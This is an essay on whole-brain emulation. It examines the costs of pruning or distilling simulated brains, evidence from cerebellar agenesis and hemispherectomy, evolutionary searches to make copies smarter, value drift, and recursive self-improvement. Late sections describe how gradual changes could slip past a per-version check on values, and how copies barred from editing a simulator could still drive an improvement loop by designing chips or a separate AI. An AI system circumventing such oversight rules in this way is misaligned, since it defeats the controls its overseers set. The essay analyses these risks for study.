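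The hardest problem Overcoming Bias raises is what to do with the knowledge the copies gain. If a thousand copies spend a year on different jobs, there may be no way to merge them into one mind that knows all thousand jobs. The operator could keep every copy and let them diverge, or keep one and lose most of what the others learned. A superorganism that relied on short-lived copies of a single mind would therefore probably innovate less.

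Shulman also proposes a method that could improve the quality of the copies' thinking without merging them. An operator would teach thousands of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best one and start the next round from it. Every copy would learn in the ordinary way, so nobody would need to edit its brain. After enough rounds, the result might be better educated than any human has ever been. However, ten rounds of a year's study each, with 1,000 copies running at three times human speed, would take more than three years and cost about $2.3 trillion at current prices.

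It is also unclear how much there is to gain. Chalmers recalls a teacher suggesting that the argument for an intelligence explosion should also apply to teaching, since a superb teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the brain might make each round of improvement smaller than the last. A superorganism's best student would face the same limits, because it would still have a human brain.

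## Removing the parts of a brain that a task does not need

The argument's second claim is that a copy is useful in practice only after someone removes the circuits its job does not need, such as those for breathing, digestion or walking. An engineer could delete whole regions, delete single synapses, or replace a region with a smaller trained network that performs the same function. All three methods could lower the cost of a copy but could also damage abilities the job needs.

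### Which regions are expensive to keep

On the estimates given earlier, the cost of a copy depends mainly on the memory needed to store its synapses. Deleting a region therefore saves much money only if the region has many synapses, and the regions that seem least useful for accounting work have few.

*Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) reports that 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the head and coordinates movement, and 19% are in the cerebral cortex. That leaves about 1% for everything else, including the brain stem, which controls breathing and heartbeat. Deleting the brain stem would save very little computation and might ruin the simulated brain, because the brain stem also contains cells that keep the rest of the brain awake. In people, even a small injury to the upper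 brain stem can cause a coma.

The cerebellum looks like a much better candidate. However, about 99% of the neurons in the model built by Yamaura and colleagues are granule cells, which are tiny and have few connections. Their human-scale cerebellum has 68.6 billion neurons but only 5.4 trillion synapses, or about 80 per neuron, compared with about 2,000 per neuron in the brain as a whole. Here is what deleting it would save, using the earlier cost figures for a complete copy:

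| | Whole brain | Cerebellum | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 69 billion | 80% |
| Synapses | 170 trillion | 5.4 trillion | 3% |
| FLOP per second, event-driven | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 75% |
| Chips to hold the synapses | 40,000 | 1,300 | 3% |

The copy would need only a quarter as much arithmetic, but the cost of running it would fall only from $80,000 an hour to about $77,000, because arithmetic was not the bottleneck.

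The true saving could be larger, because the model probably has too few synapses. *Purkinje cells* carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites* estimates that each one may receive 500,000 to 1 million inputs in humans, but the model's connection rules give each only about 4,000. If a human has 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, a commonly quoted range, together they would receive 7.5 to 30 trillion inputs, or 4% to 18% of all the synapses in the table.

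The other totals are uncertain too. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that the evidence is consistent with an average of 61 to 99 billion neurons. AI Impacts' *Scale of the human brain* quotes two textbook figures for synapses in the cerebral cortex, 60 trillion and 240 trillion. Even so, deleting the cerebellum would probably save less than a fifth of the computation.

### People born without a cerebellum

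A few people have grown up without a cerebellum, which gives some evidence about what a simulated brain would lose without one. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2022) describes a middle-aged accountant who saw doctors about back pain and learned from a scan that she had no cerebellum. Doctors had diagnosed her with cerebral palsy when she was two. She had poor balance all her life, broke bones in falls, and spoke in a flat, slurred voice, but her cognitive impairments were mild. The second patient, a retired mechanic of 70, had left school after grade 5 and had much more trouble speaking.

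*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum. She first stood unaided at four, spoke intelligibly at six and walked at seven, but never ran or jumped. She had mild mental impairment, but was married and had a daughter.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, later tested a 26-year-old, apparently the same woman, alongside 12 people with typical brains. One test was eyeblink conditioning, in which a person learns to blink at a signal that comes just before something irritates the eye. She could not learn this after a week of extensive training. When asked to reproduce intervals of time, she made those under a second too long and those of several seconds too short.

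Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, report that every well-studied case of this kind involved both motor and cognitive impairments. They therefore call it a "neuromyth" that people can do without a cerebellum, though these cases are sometimes cited as proof. People without a healthy cerebellum can often manage a task, and may score in the normal range on tests, but they are slower, less accurate and worse at learning new skills.

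The known adults with cerebellar agenesis are probably also among the least affected. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing* quotes Yu and colleagues as saying that most people with the condition are infants or children with severe mental impairment and other brain abnormalities. Outcomes vary widely even among adults. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes two people with only a small remnant of cerebellum, a woman with mild cognitive impairment and a man with severe impairment.

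A copy of Alice without a cerebellum might therefore still do accounts, but probably less well than Alice. It would also have trouble speaking and typing, because the cerebellum helps to time the commands that a simulated person must send to real or simulated muscles. A saving of 3% to 18% does not seem worth these losses.

### Living with half a cortex

Large savings would have to come from the cerebral cortex, which has most of the synapses. The most extreme human evidence about losing cortex comes from hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the cerebrum, usually in children, to stop severe epilepsy. Afterwards, most patients have a weak arm and leg on one side and are blind in half of their visual field.

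People who lose one hemisphere of the brain in childhood can keep much of their ability to think. Fiez and Stoodley note that language can be remarkably well preserved after a child loses the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. Granovetter and colleagues tested people who had undergone a hemispherectomy as children (*With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition*, 2022). These people averaged over 80% correct on both faces and words, whichever hemisphere remained, but did significantly worse than people with both hemispheres.

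A copy with half a cortex might need about half as many chips, so it would still cost roughly $40,000 an hour. That is 200 times what a senior professional costs, and the copy would probably be worse at the job.

### Why a sudden deletion is different

All of these people had years to adapt. A brain that never had a cerebellum develops without relying on one, and a child's remaining hemisphere gradually takes over work the other would have done. An engineer who deletes part of an adult brain removes something the rest of the brain has relied on for decades.

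The deleted part would also stop sending its background signals. In the simulation by Yamaura and colleagues, the neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellum fired an average of 27 times a second even at rest. Without those spikes, the cells that normally receive them would behave differently, and so would the cells they connect to. The engineer could feed in artificial spikes at the same average rate, which might keep the rest of the brain stable but would not replace anything the cerebellum had been computing.

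Stroke is probably the closest human comparison, since it can destroy tissue within hours. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* cites stroke as a reason to think that removing a section would reduce an emulation's abilities without ending them. This seems right, but many patients do badly at first and improve over months. Fiez and Stoodley give the example of Broca's aphasia, which makes speech slow and effortful. People tend to recover if the damage is limited to the front part of the brain's language area. Recovery depends partly on plasticity, so a frozen simulation would probably stay as impaired as it was on the first day.

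A copy that can learn might recover, but six months of rehabilitation at human speed would cost about $350 million. The operator would have to pay only once, because it could then duplicate the recovered copy.

An engineer could also weaken a region's connections by 1% a day while the copy keeps working, which no surgeon can do. Slow-growing brain tumours often cause much milder symptoms than strokes of the same size, presumably because the surrounding tissue has time to adjust. Gradual deletion therefore seems more promising than sudden deletion, though nobody has tried it on a simulated brain that can think.

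Some damage might not be apparent for years. The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and some people born without it have normal intelligence. Guadarrama-Ortiz, Choreño-Parra and de la Rosa-Arredondo (2020) warn in *Isolated agenesis of the corpus callosum and normal general intelligence development* that even these people may develop subtle difficulties as they get older and face harder mental work. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes a girl without a cerebellum who was followed from the age of five. Her verbal memory had declined by the age of 11, and her behaviour and everyday skills became much worse at 15. Her case is hard to interpret because she also had a malformed cortex and rare gene variants.

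### Why a quiet circuit may still be needed

An engineer could look for parts to delete by recording which neurons fire while the copy works. The fruit fly model shows why this is risky. Its strongest sugar input activated only 455 of 127,400 neurons. Because a neuron that never fires sends nothing to the others, an engineer could delete the rest, over 99% of the brain, without changing the simulated fly's response to sugar.

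But the deleted neurons would include the ones that detect bitter tastes. In the full model those neurons suppress feeding, and in nature bitterness is often a sign of poison. The pruned fly would pass every test with sugar but would eat bitter food that the full model would reject.

A human accountant presumably has many circuits like this, such as those that make her suspicious when a client's story changes. Suppose a job needs some circuit once every 1,000 hours on average. A 100-hour test would miss it about 90% of the time, because $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the engineer would need to run the copy for about 3,000 hours, which would cost $240 million.

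Another method is to silence a part and see what changes, as the fly researchers did with 200 neurons. This gives better evidence than a recording, but it can miss a part that has a backup. If either of two circuits can do a job, silencing only one has no effect, and an engineer who then deletes both removes the ability. Testing every neuron in a human brain this way, at one minute each, would cost over $100 trillion, so engineers would have to delete neurons in large groups.

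The results would also be hard to interpret. Because brain simulations are chaotic, engineers would need to run both the pruned copy and the original many times and compare their ranges of behaviour.

### Deleting the weakest synapses

Simulating synapses is the main expense, so the most direct way to save money is to delete some throughout the brain while keeping every region. Living brains also lose synapses as they grow up. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (Huttenlocher, 1979) found that the density there peaks at age one to two, about 50% above the adult level, and falls until about age 16. A child therefore loses roughly a third of the peak density, but this takes about 14 years, during which new synapses keep forming and experience affects which ones survive. An adult brain has already lost these synapses, so it may have fewer to spare.

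The 2026 chip estimates assume that engineers could go much further and delete the weakest 50% to 90% of an adult's synapses, which would cut the memory needed by a factor of 2 to 10. Nobody has tested this on a biologically detailed brain simulation. The idea is plausible because a minority of strong synapses account for much of the total strength, but the combined strength of the weak ones is not negligible.

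For a rough calculation, suppose that the logarithms of synaptic strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If an engineer deletes the weakest fraction $q$ of the synapses, the share of total strength that is lost is

$$L(q) = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q) - \sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $\sigma = 1$, which is close to what recordings from rat cortex suggest:

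| Synapses deleted | Total strength lost | Chips left, of 40,000 | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| 70% | 32% | 12,000 | $24,000 |
| 90% | 61% | 4,000 | $8,000 |

The brain might compensate for a loss of 16%, but a loss of 61% would silence many neurons. An engineer could multiply the remaining strengths by about 2.6 to restore the total. However, each neuron would respond to a different mix of inputs than before, and the weak synapses may store some of what Alice knows. Some weak synapses may also be about to strengthen, so a heavily pruned copy might have less room to learn.

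It would also be hard to tell which synapses are weak, since wiring maps do not measure strength directly.

Research on artificial neural networks gives some idea of how much can be removed. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han et al., 2015) removed the weakest connections from an image-recognition network. It could remove about half of them without retraining the network or losing accuracy, and nearly 90% (from 61 million to 6.7 million) by alternating between pruning and retraining. These results are surprisingly close to the two ends of the range for brains, and suggest that removing the larger share from a brain would need something like retraining.

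Removing connections by strength alone works less well in large language models. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2023) removed half of a model's 7 billion connections. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 5.7 to 17.3 when they removed the weakest connections, but only to 7.3 when they also took into account how active each connection's input was. Engineers with a running brain simulation could use activity in the same way, as long as they recorded it in enough rare situations.

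More recent work still relies on retraining. For its Nemotron Nano 2 model (2025), Nvidia cut a language model from 12 billion connections to 9 billion, a reduction of only a quarter, and trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, came closer to reducing a model to a single task. They trained small language models in which almost all connections were zero, then removed everything not needed for a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right mark. What remained was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability, but it could do only that task.

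These results are encouraging for pruning in general but are weak evidence about brains. An artificial network has a clear measure of error, and engineers can retrain all of its connections to reduce that error. There is no such measure of whether a pruned copy of Alice's brain is still Alice. The copy could practise its job after each round of pruning, but practice changes synapses through local rules and may not restore what was lost.

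### Replacing a region with a smaller network

Engineers could replace a region instead of deleting it, using *distillation*, which means training a smaller network to reproduce the behavior of all or part of a larger model. They would first run the full copy and record every spike that enters or leaves the region. Then they would train a network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, connect it in place of the region, and test the whole brain again.

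Researchers have done something like this for a single simulated neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed model of one large cortical neuron would fire. The best networks did this very well, even for kinds of input that were not in the training data, but they needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. So distillation can be accurate, but the replacement may be surprisingly complicated.

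A replacement for the cerebellum can be much smaller if the task is narrow. *Artificial cerebellum on FPGA* describes a model with about 10,000 neurons that runs in real time on a single programmable chip. In earlier work, 4,096 granule cells were enough to keep a two-wheeled robot balanced, compared with about 68 billion in the model by Yamaura and colleagues. A simulated accountant might need only a crude replacement that keeps its speech and typing well timed. But nobody knows how small the replacement could be if it also had to do whatever the cerebellum does for thinking.

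Learning is a bigger problem. A network trained on one month of recordings would reproduce what the region did in that month, but the original would have kept changing, and a replacement with fixed connections would not. To distil how the region learns, the engineers would need recordings of it learning many different things, perhaps over years, which would be very expensive. They would probably manage to distil a few seconds of behaviour sooner than the way a person's beliefs change over a decade.

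Distilling the whole person at once would be even harder if the engineers could use only outward behaviour, because a brain produces tens of billions of spikes a second but only a few spoken words. The distilled model might make up memories, like the language model trained on a diary.

The savings from distillation and pruning would also overlap. If half of a region's synapses are redundant, an engineer can remove that redundancy by deleting synapses or by training a smaller network, but using both methods would not double the savings. Multiplying the savings from different methods as if they were independent would therefore overstate the total.

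### What an operator would want to remove

The author of *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argued in 2015 that operators would prune and alter emulations until there were hardly any left. The argument assumes that a simulated brain is malleable, meaning that engineers can change it easily and still have something that works. The thread's "Boss" would then have several reasons to change it:

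- The altered brain could do more work with less computing power.
- It would concentrate on its task.
- If it no longer counted as a person, the Boss could switch it on and off without moral or legal obligations.
- It would be less likely to attract regulators or protesters who might stop the work.

Engineers could find the right changes by running thousands or even billions of automated experiments on copies. The thread's author concludes that there would only ever be an economy of brain-like components, not one of emulations. Even people who wanted to live on as simulations might choose some edits, for example to avoid dementia.

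Bostrom had described a darker version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one of his scenarios, it becomes possible to separate the skills of uploaded minds into modules and connect modules from different people. An upload could then rent arithmetic or language skills instead of maintaining its own. Uploads that kept all their abilities would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually push them out. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters. Bostrom did not predict this, and he allowed that the most efficient bundle of skills might be about the size of a human mind.

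Both arguments are reasonable about incentives but probably too optimistic about how easily engineers could remove parts of a brain. The missing-cerebellum cases suggest that even a part known mainly for movement contributes to speech, timing and thought. Natural selection also favored removing useless tissue, since brains use a lot of energy and large heads make childbirth dangerous. An accountant's brain surely has some parts that the job doesn't need, because brains evolved for survival, but those parts may be hard to separate from the rest. Experiments on copies would also cost far more than the thread's author expected, unless hardware became much cheaper.

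Another possibility raised in the thread was that AI not based on neuroscience would take over first. This now looks much more likely, because language models are so much cheaper that employers would have little reason to turn Alice into a focused worker. Bostrom's worry applies more to uploads that have to earn their own running costs, because they might have to give up parts of themselves to afford to run the rest.

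### Whether pruning is necessary, and who would do it

A complete copy of a brain can do a job without pruning, so pruning is needed only to reduce the cost. At current prices, it would not reduce the cost enough. Cutting it from $80,000 to $200 an hour would require fitting the copy onto 100 chips, which means keeping about one synapse in 400. No human evidence suggests that a person could survive that. Most of the neurons would also have to be simplified or removed, since 100 chips could do only a few per cent of their arithmetic. Less drastic pruning would help buyers who need that particular brain, but they would also have the most to lose from a mistake.

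The simulated person would not need write access for any of this. An engineer could save the copy's state, delete some entries from its list of connections, and run the pruned copy and the original on the same tests. If the pruned copy did badly, the engineer could restore the saved state, which a surgeon cannot do with a brain. Pruning would not change the simulator code. Distillation does require new code, because the program has to run a second kind of network and exchange spikes with it, but an outside engineer could write that too.

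A pruned copy could help by describing what felt different, as a patient does, but its reports would not be enough. Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke sincerely deny that anything is wrong, and the copy might be just as unaware of what it had lost.

After the tests, the engineer could lock the code and the brain data, and the pruned copy would be no more able to edit itself than Alice was. So the third claim, that pruning requires someone to change the brain data or the code, is correct, but it is not a reason to let the copy make those changes.

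## Altering a simulated brain to make it smarter

The argument's third claim is right that someone has to edit a copy to make it smarter than the original. But the ability to edit a copy is of little use without a way to find the right changes, and nobody knows how to make a human brain much smarter. The main advantage of a copy is that engineers could try a change, test it and undo it.

### Read access and write access

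jpaulson (2014), in *The first AI probably won’t be very smart*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the first human-level AIs would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. One reason was that a mind can't necessarily improve itself just because it can read its own source code. People can already buy a readout of their own DNA for a few thousand dollars, and nobody has used one to become more and more intelligent.

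One commenter replied that write access is what matters, and that simulated minds will probably have it. The commenter also said DNA is the wrong thing to read, since it describes how to build a brain and not what a finished brain contains. Another commenter pointed to the "debugging cycle", the time it takes to find out whether a change works. Someone who altered a few letters of DNA to raise intelligence would have to wait years for a child to grow up, but a programmer can often test a change almost at once.

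jpaulson answered that live access to one's own neurons would probably be useless, because they change too quickly and would also react to the attempt to study them. This is a good objection to a mind that edits itself while it is running. It doesn't apply to an operator who stops the copy, studies the saved state for as long as necessary and then edits that.

The commenters seem right that write access and quick tests matter more than read access. But the DNA comparison shows that reading achieves little without understanding. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) puts the human genome at 750 megabytes, and biologists still can't read most of it the way a programmer reads code. A detailed copy of a brain would contain 2.7 petabytes of synapse data, 3.6 million times as much, with no notes on what any of it is for. Engineers would therefore rely heavily on trial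 and error, and debugging a mind may take much longer than debugging an ordinary program. They could load an edited brain quickly, but finding out whether it had become a better engineer could take as long as an engineering project.

### Settings, connections and modules

The simplest edit changes one setting in many cells at once, as a drug does. Sotala suggests that uploads could imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic engineering this way. Engineers would need to know which receptors a drug acts on and how strongly, and the simulation would have to include the relevant signalling chemicals. Engineers could then measure the result within hours, using standard tests of speed, memory and accuracy.

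Existing drugs suggest that the gains would be real but limited. A review by srconstantin (2016) found that several stimulants have large effects on healthy people, but that caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine only speed up reactions, without improving memory or accuracy. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, work much better in people who are short of sleep. An operator who can restart a copy from a rested state would gain little from this.

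An edit to a simulated brain could be more precise than a drug, since it could change receptors in only one region. Yudkowsky suggests that people who could modify their own code would reduce their boredom when doing their taxes. This would help them work more steadily but would not make them smarter.

Engineers could also add connections. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT notes that long-distance fibres and their insulation make up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between distant regions matters for intelligence. In a living person, electrodes could link regions, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and a large effect would probably take over a million. Electrodes also kill neurons near where they enter.

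None of this is a problem in a simulation, where adding a million connections just means adding a million entries to a file. Even 100 million extra neurons, the scale TsviBT considers for transplants, would add less than $100 to the $80,000 hourly cost of running a complete copy, if each had the usual 2,000 synapses.

The hard part is knowing where the connections should go. A commenter who had spent years on the subject warned that wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem than too few neurons, and that the new fibres people grow after a brain injury sometimes make things worse. Engineers would need to know how a brain wires new cells into working circuits, and the copy's learning rules would have to be good enough to use them. The copy might need months of practice before a test could show whether the change had worked. Sotala suggests that extra parallel capacity might act like a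 larger working memory. Engineers could test this by having the copy repeat longer and longer strings of digits, but finding out whether it also reasoned better would take much longer.

A third possibility is to link the brain to a new module. A calculator is the easiest example, because people take minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers and a processor takes almost no time. Engineers would have to recognise the neural activity that shows Alice intends to multiply, decode the numbers from her neurons, and write the answer back in a form her brain can use. They could easily check whether the link worked, but it would save Alice only the few seconds it takes to type the numbers into an ordinary calculator.

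Sotala describes a more ambitious module, Yudkowsky's proposed "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, someone with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two very different-looking programs do the same thing. Timed programming tasks would measure the benefit well. To build it, though, engineers would first have to understand how cortex represents things, and TsviBT's main complaint about brain-computer interfaces is that nobody knows what code would be useful to neurons. Sotala also concedes that uploads may be harder to modify than an AI designed to be easy to modify.

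### Searching for improvements without understanding them

Evolutionary search requires much less understanding, because it finds improvements by testing random changes:

1. Copy a saved brain 1,000 times.
2. In each copy, change a few settings at random, such as how fast one type of synapse learns.
3. Give every copy the same test.
4. Keep the copy with the best score and stop the others.
5. Start again from the winner.

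Engineers would need to know only which settings to vary. Changing single synapses would not work, because a single one of the brain's 170 trillion synapses has no measurable effect on intelligence.

How much each round achieves depends on how much the random changes matter and how accurate the test is. The average true gain from choosing the best scorer is roughly

$$G = k\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} - m$$

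Here $m$ is the average harm done by a random change, $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes' true effects, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the test's errors. The best copy in a group usually scores $k$ standard deviations above the group's average, where $k$ is about 3.24 for 1,000 copies.

Nobody knows the true values for a brain. Suppose that a random change lowers ability by 1 IQ point on average, that the effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a one-hour test has a typical error of 5. Then

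$$G = 3.24 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{4+25}} - 1 \approx 1.4$$

The winner would appear to have gained about 16 points, but nearly all of that would be luck.

If the gains kept adding up, ten rounds would raise the copy's score by 14 points. At three times human speed, the ten rounds would cost about $270 million. Running all the copies at once would take 40 million chips, but a single 40,000-chip machine could run them one after another in about two weeks per round. Using a million copies instead of a thousand would cost a thousand times as much and raise the gain per round only from 1.4 points to 2.6.

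### Why slow tests limit the search

Fourteen points for $270 million sounds like a bargain to a large company, but they would be points on a one-hour test. The search would favour any change that helps with short puzzles, including changes that make a copy worse at learning, less able to finish a long project, or slowly less sane. Engineers who want a better scientist have to test something closer to science, which takes longer. Here is what ten rounds with 1,000 variants would take if all of them ran at once, at three times human speed:

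| Test | Length for each copy | Time for ten rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 1 hour | 3 hours | $270 million |
| Learning a new skill | 1 month | 100 days | $190 billion |
| A research project | 1 year | 3.3 years | $2.3 trillion |

Engineers could save money by giving every copy the puzzles but only the ten best the year-long project. Ten rounds would then cost about $24 billion but still take over three years, because extra copies can't shorten a project that takes one mind a year. Only faster hardware could shorten it, and that would speed up only the thinking.

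TsviBT expects the same difficulty with emulations in general. Experiments that show whether a whole brain works better would be extremely expensive, and tests of single parts are hard to interpret because it is unclear what to compare them with. Evolution had the same problem, but it had millions of years to work through it.

One proposal is that uploaded people could set off an intelligence explosion by running such a search on copies of themselves. It comes with a warning that selecting for intelligence could also change the copies' values, because nobody understands brains well. The altered minds might eventually be clever enough to improve themselves further without more damage, but their values might have changed too much by then. Long gaps between rounds would give each generation time to look for safer methods. Another option is to stop after a few rounds and have the moderately smarter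 minds work on designing safe AI instead.

Both precautions work only if everyone with the technology takes them, so the proposal is best suited to strict regulation or a monopoly. Competition would be a serious problem, because a group that used one-hour tests could complete thousands of rounds while a careful group completed one.

The search would also produce many damaged copies, since most random changes do harm. Someone willing to create thousands of damaged copies of themselves may not be cautious enough to be put in charge. The first people to be uploaded might also be unusually willing to take risks, because early scans would probably destroy their brains.

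### Why brains are hard to improve

Yudkowsky later argued that a human brain is not built for upgrades. Each part evolved to work with the others as they are, so an apparent improvement to one part can disrupt the rest.

Williams syndrome is caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and talkative and lack the usual fear of strangers, but they have great trouble with shapes and may never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon links this to a frontal cortex of normal size in a brain whose rear part is too small, so that signals from the front have too much influence. If he is right, enlarging a simulated brain's frontal cortex to make it smarter might have some of the same effects.

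This explanation is uncertain. People with the syndrome might talk well simply because they practise what they can do, though practice would not explain why they don't fear strangers. Psychosis is probably better evidence that brains are fragile, since some drugs, or even lack of sleep, can cause it in a normally wired brain.

Yudkowsky also expects each edit to be riskier than the last, as the brain moves further from the conditions it evolved in. Even if each edit had the same 5% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of avoiding it would fall to 60% after ten edits and 8% after fifty. Some kinds of madness might also take a long time to appear, so a copy could pass its tests and serve as the starting point for several more rounds of edits before anyone noticed.

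Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn this kind of worry into a test. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why people haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. According to Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the chapter, there are three kinds of good answer:

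- **The tradeoffs have changed.** Something that was too costly for hunter-gatherers may be worth having now.
- **Evolution could not produce it.** For example, no animal could have evolved a silicon chip.
- **People want something different.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is often not what people care about.

If no answer fits, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. Sleeping less might be a good idea if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands. An edit that removed a copy's need for sleep could therefore damage its memory or judgement, even though the copy has no body to rest.

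It is easier to explain why evolution did not give us the concentration to look at a spreadsheet for hours, as an accountant must. Hunter-gatherers had to watch for predators and enemies. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly small changes to the brain might also greatly improve mathematical ability, because there has been little selection for it. These changes might worsen the sense of smell or direction, but that would matter little to a simulated accountant.

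### Limits that software does not share

The best reply to the challenge is that brains evolved under limits that a simulation does not have. A brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in a newborn. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. These limits help explain why human brains are not larger. A simulated copy with 10% more neurons and synapses would cost about $8,000 an hour more to run.

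Adding neurons to a simulated brain would probably bring only a modest benefit. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of very roughly 10%, so a brain 10% larger would add about 6 IQ points if size itself is the cause. This evidence comes from people who grew up with larger brains, so it is a weak guide to the effect of adding neurons to an adult brain. Nobody knows how a human brain with, say, 50% more neurons should be organised.

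Evolution also can't make several changes at once if each is harmful on its own. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter words stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A spare word could stand for a new amino acid, but changing its meaning would ruin proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. An engineer could make any number of changes to a simulated brain at once, but this helps only if the engineer knows which changes belong together. A random search would have nearly as much trouble finding them as evolution did.

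Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation raising fitness by 0.1% could take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. For humans that is about 230,000 years, so some useful changes may not have had time to spread.

So improvements to the human brain very likely exist. Small ones, such as better focus, seem feasible once a good copy exists, but large ones would require much better knowledge of the brain or very long searches. Yudkowsky himself now seems more hopeful about making people smarter. TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky suggests it as a way, or the main way, to avoid disaster from AI if people can delay its creation. But TsviBT prefers altering the genes of future children, and the overview treats brain emulation as more difficult and riskier.

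### When a copy stops being an emulation

An emulation has to behave within the range expected of the original brain. A copy of Alice that is slightly more alert is still within her range, because Alice is sometimes that alert after coffee, but a copy that can hold 30 numbers in mind is outside it. Any large improvement therefore ends the emulation by definition. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts in its opening post that minds able to change themselves would quickly choose to become something else.

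A good enough emulation of Alice's brain will care about the same things she does, so nobody has to write down her values. That is one of the main reasons to think an emulation might be safer than other human-level AI. Once engineers edit the copy, they can no longer rely on it to share her values, and they have no original to compare the new mind with. If it disagrees with Alice, they may not be able to tell whether it understands more than she did or wants different things.

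TsviBT thinks emulation carries a bigger risk of changing a person's values than other ways of making people smarter, even before anyone tries to improve the copy. The regions beneath the cortex are especially important for what people want, and they will take more work to model because their cells are more varied. Builders would probably fill in many missing details by trying things until the copy works, which is very different from how a child acquires values.

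Changes could also be too gradual to notice. Suppose engineers compare each new version with the previous one and reject the new version if more than 5% of its answers to questions about values have changed. Ten rounds that each change 4% of the answers would all pass, but up to 40% could have changed by the end. Comparing every version with the original would catch this, as long as the new version answered honestly.

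Sotala mentions two possible safeguards. The first is for a mind to prove mathematically that an edit leaves its goals intact. This seems hopeless for a brain, because nobody can state Alice's goals precisely enough to prove anything about them. The second is to test altered copies intensively. Shulman, quoted on Overcoming Bias, proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. These would give engineers much better evidence than anyone has about another person, but the engineers would still have to work out what an altered brain's activity meant.

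A mind that edits its own motives faces an extra danger. Sotala gives the example of an upload that is distressed by its friends' deaths and gives itself the delusion that they are still alive. It may then see nothing to fix, which is a good reason for someone else to keep the backups and decide when to restore one. None of the methods described here requires the upload to have write access to its own code, since an operator could make every edit and run every test.

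### Experiments on copies

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. If they are right, the ten-round search would create 10,000 people and keep one. Some of the others would probably be confused, frightened or in pain.

Operators could watch each copy's internal activity and stop the run at the first signs of suffering, though these signs might be hard to recognise in an altered brain. Alice could also consent to the experiments before anyone copied her. Her consent would be most convincing for copies that still think as she does, but the experiments are designed to change how the copies think, and some might no longer agree.

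## Self-improvement by research, without editing oneself

The argument's fourth claim, that a copy without write access cannot enter a self-improvement loop, is true only of loops in which the copy edits itself. A copy of an engineer could still design better chips, write a faster simulator or help build a separate AI, and any of these could lead to more and faster research. Whether such a loop would accelerate depends mainly on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

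### A loop that runs through other machines

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a software engineer, none of which can edit its own code.

1. The copies write a version of the simulator that needs half as many chips.
2. The company checks that people simulated with it still behave normally, and installs it.
3. The same chips can now run 200 copies.
4. The 200 copies look for the next improvement.

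The copies need to read the simulator code, but they don't need permission to change it. A rule that nobody may alter the simulator would stop this loop, but the copies could still design cheaper chips for the company to run the old simulator on, or a separate AI that takes over the research.

When the mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, he was writing about machines that design better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) follows this usage and counts an AI as recursively self-improving whether it builds an entirely new AI system or improves its own files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also says that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can achieve recursive improvement together. But greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself show that each cycle's gains feed into the next.

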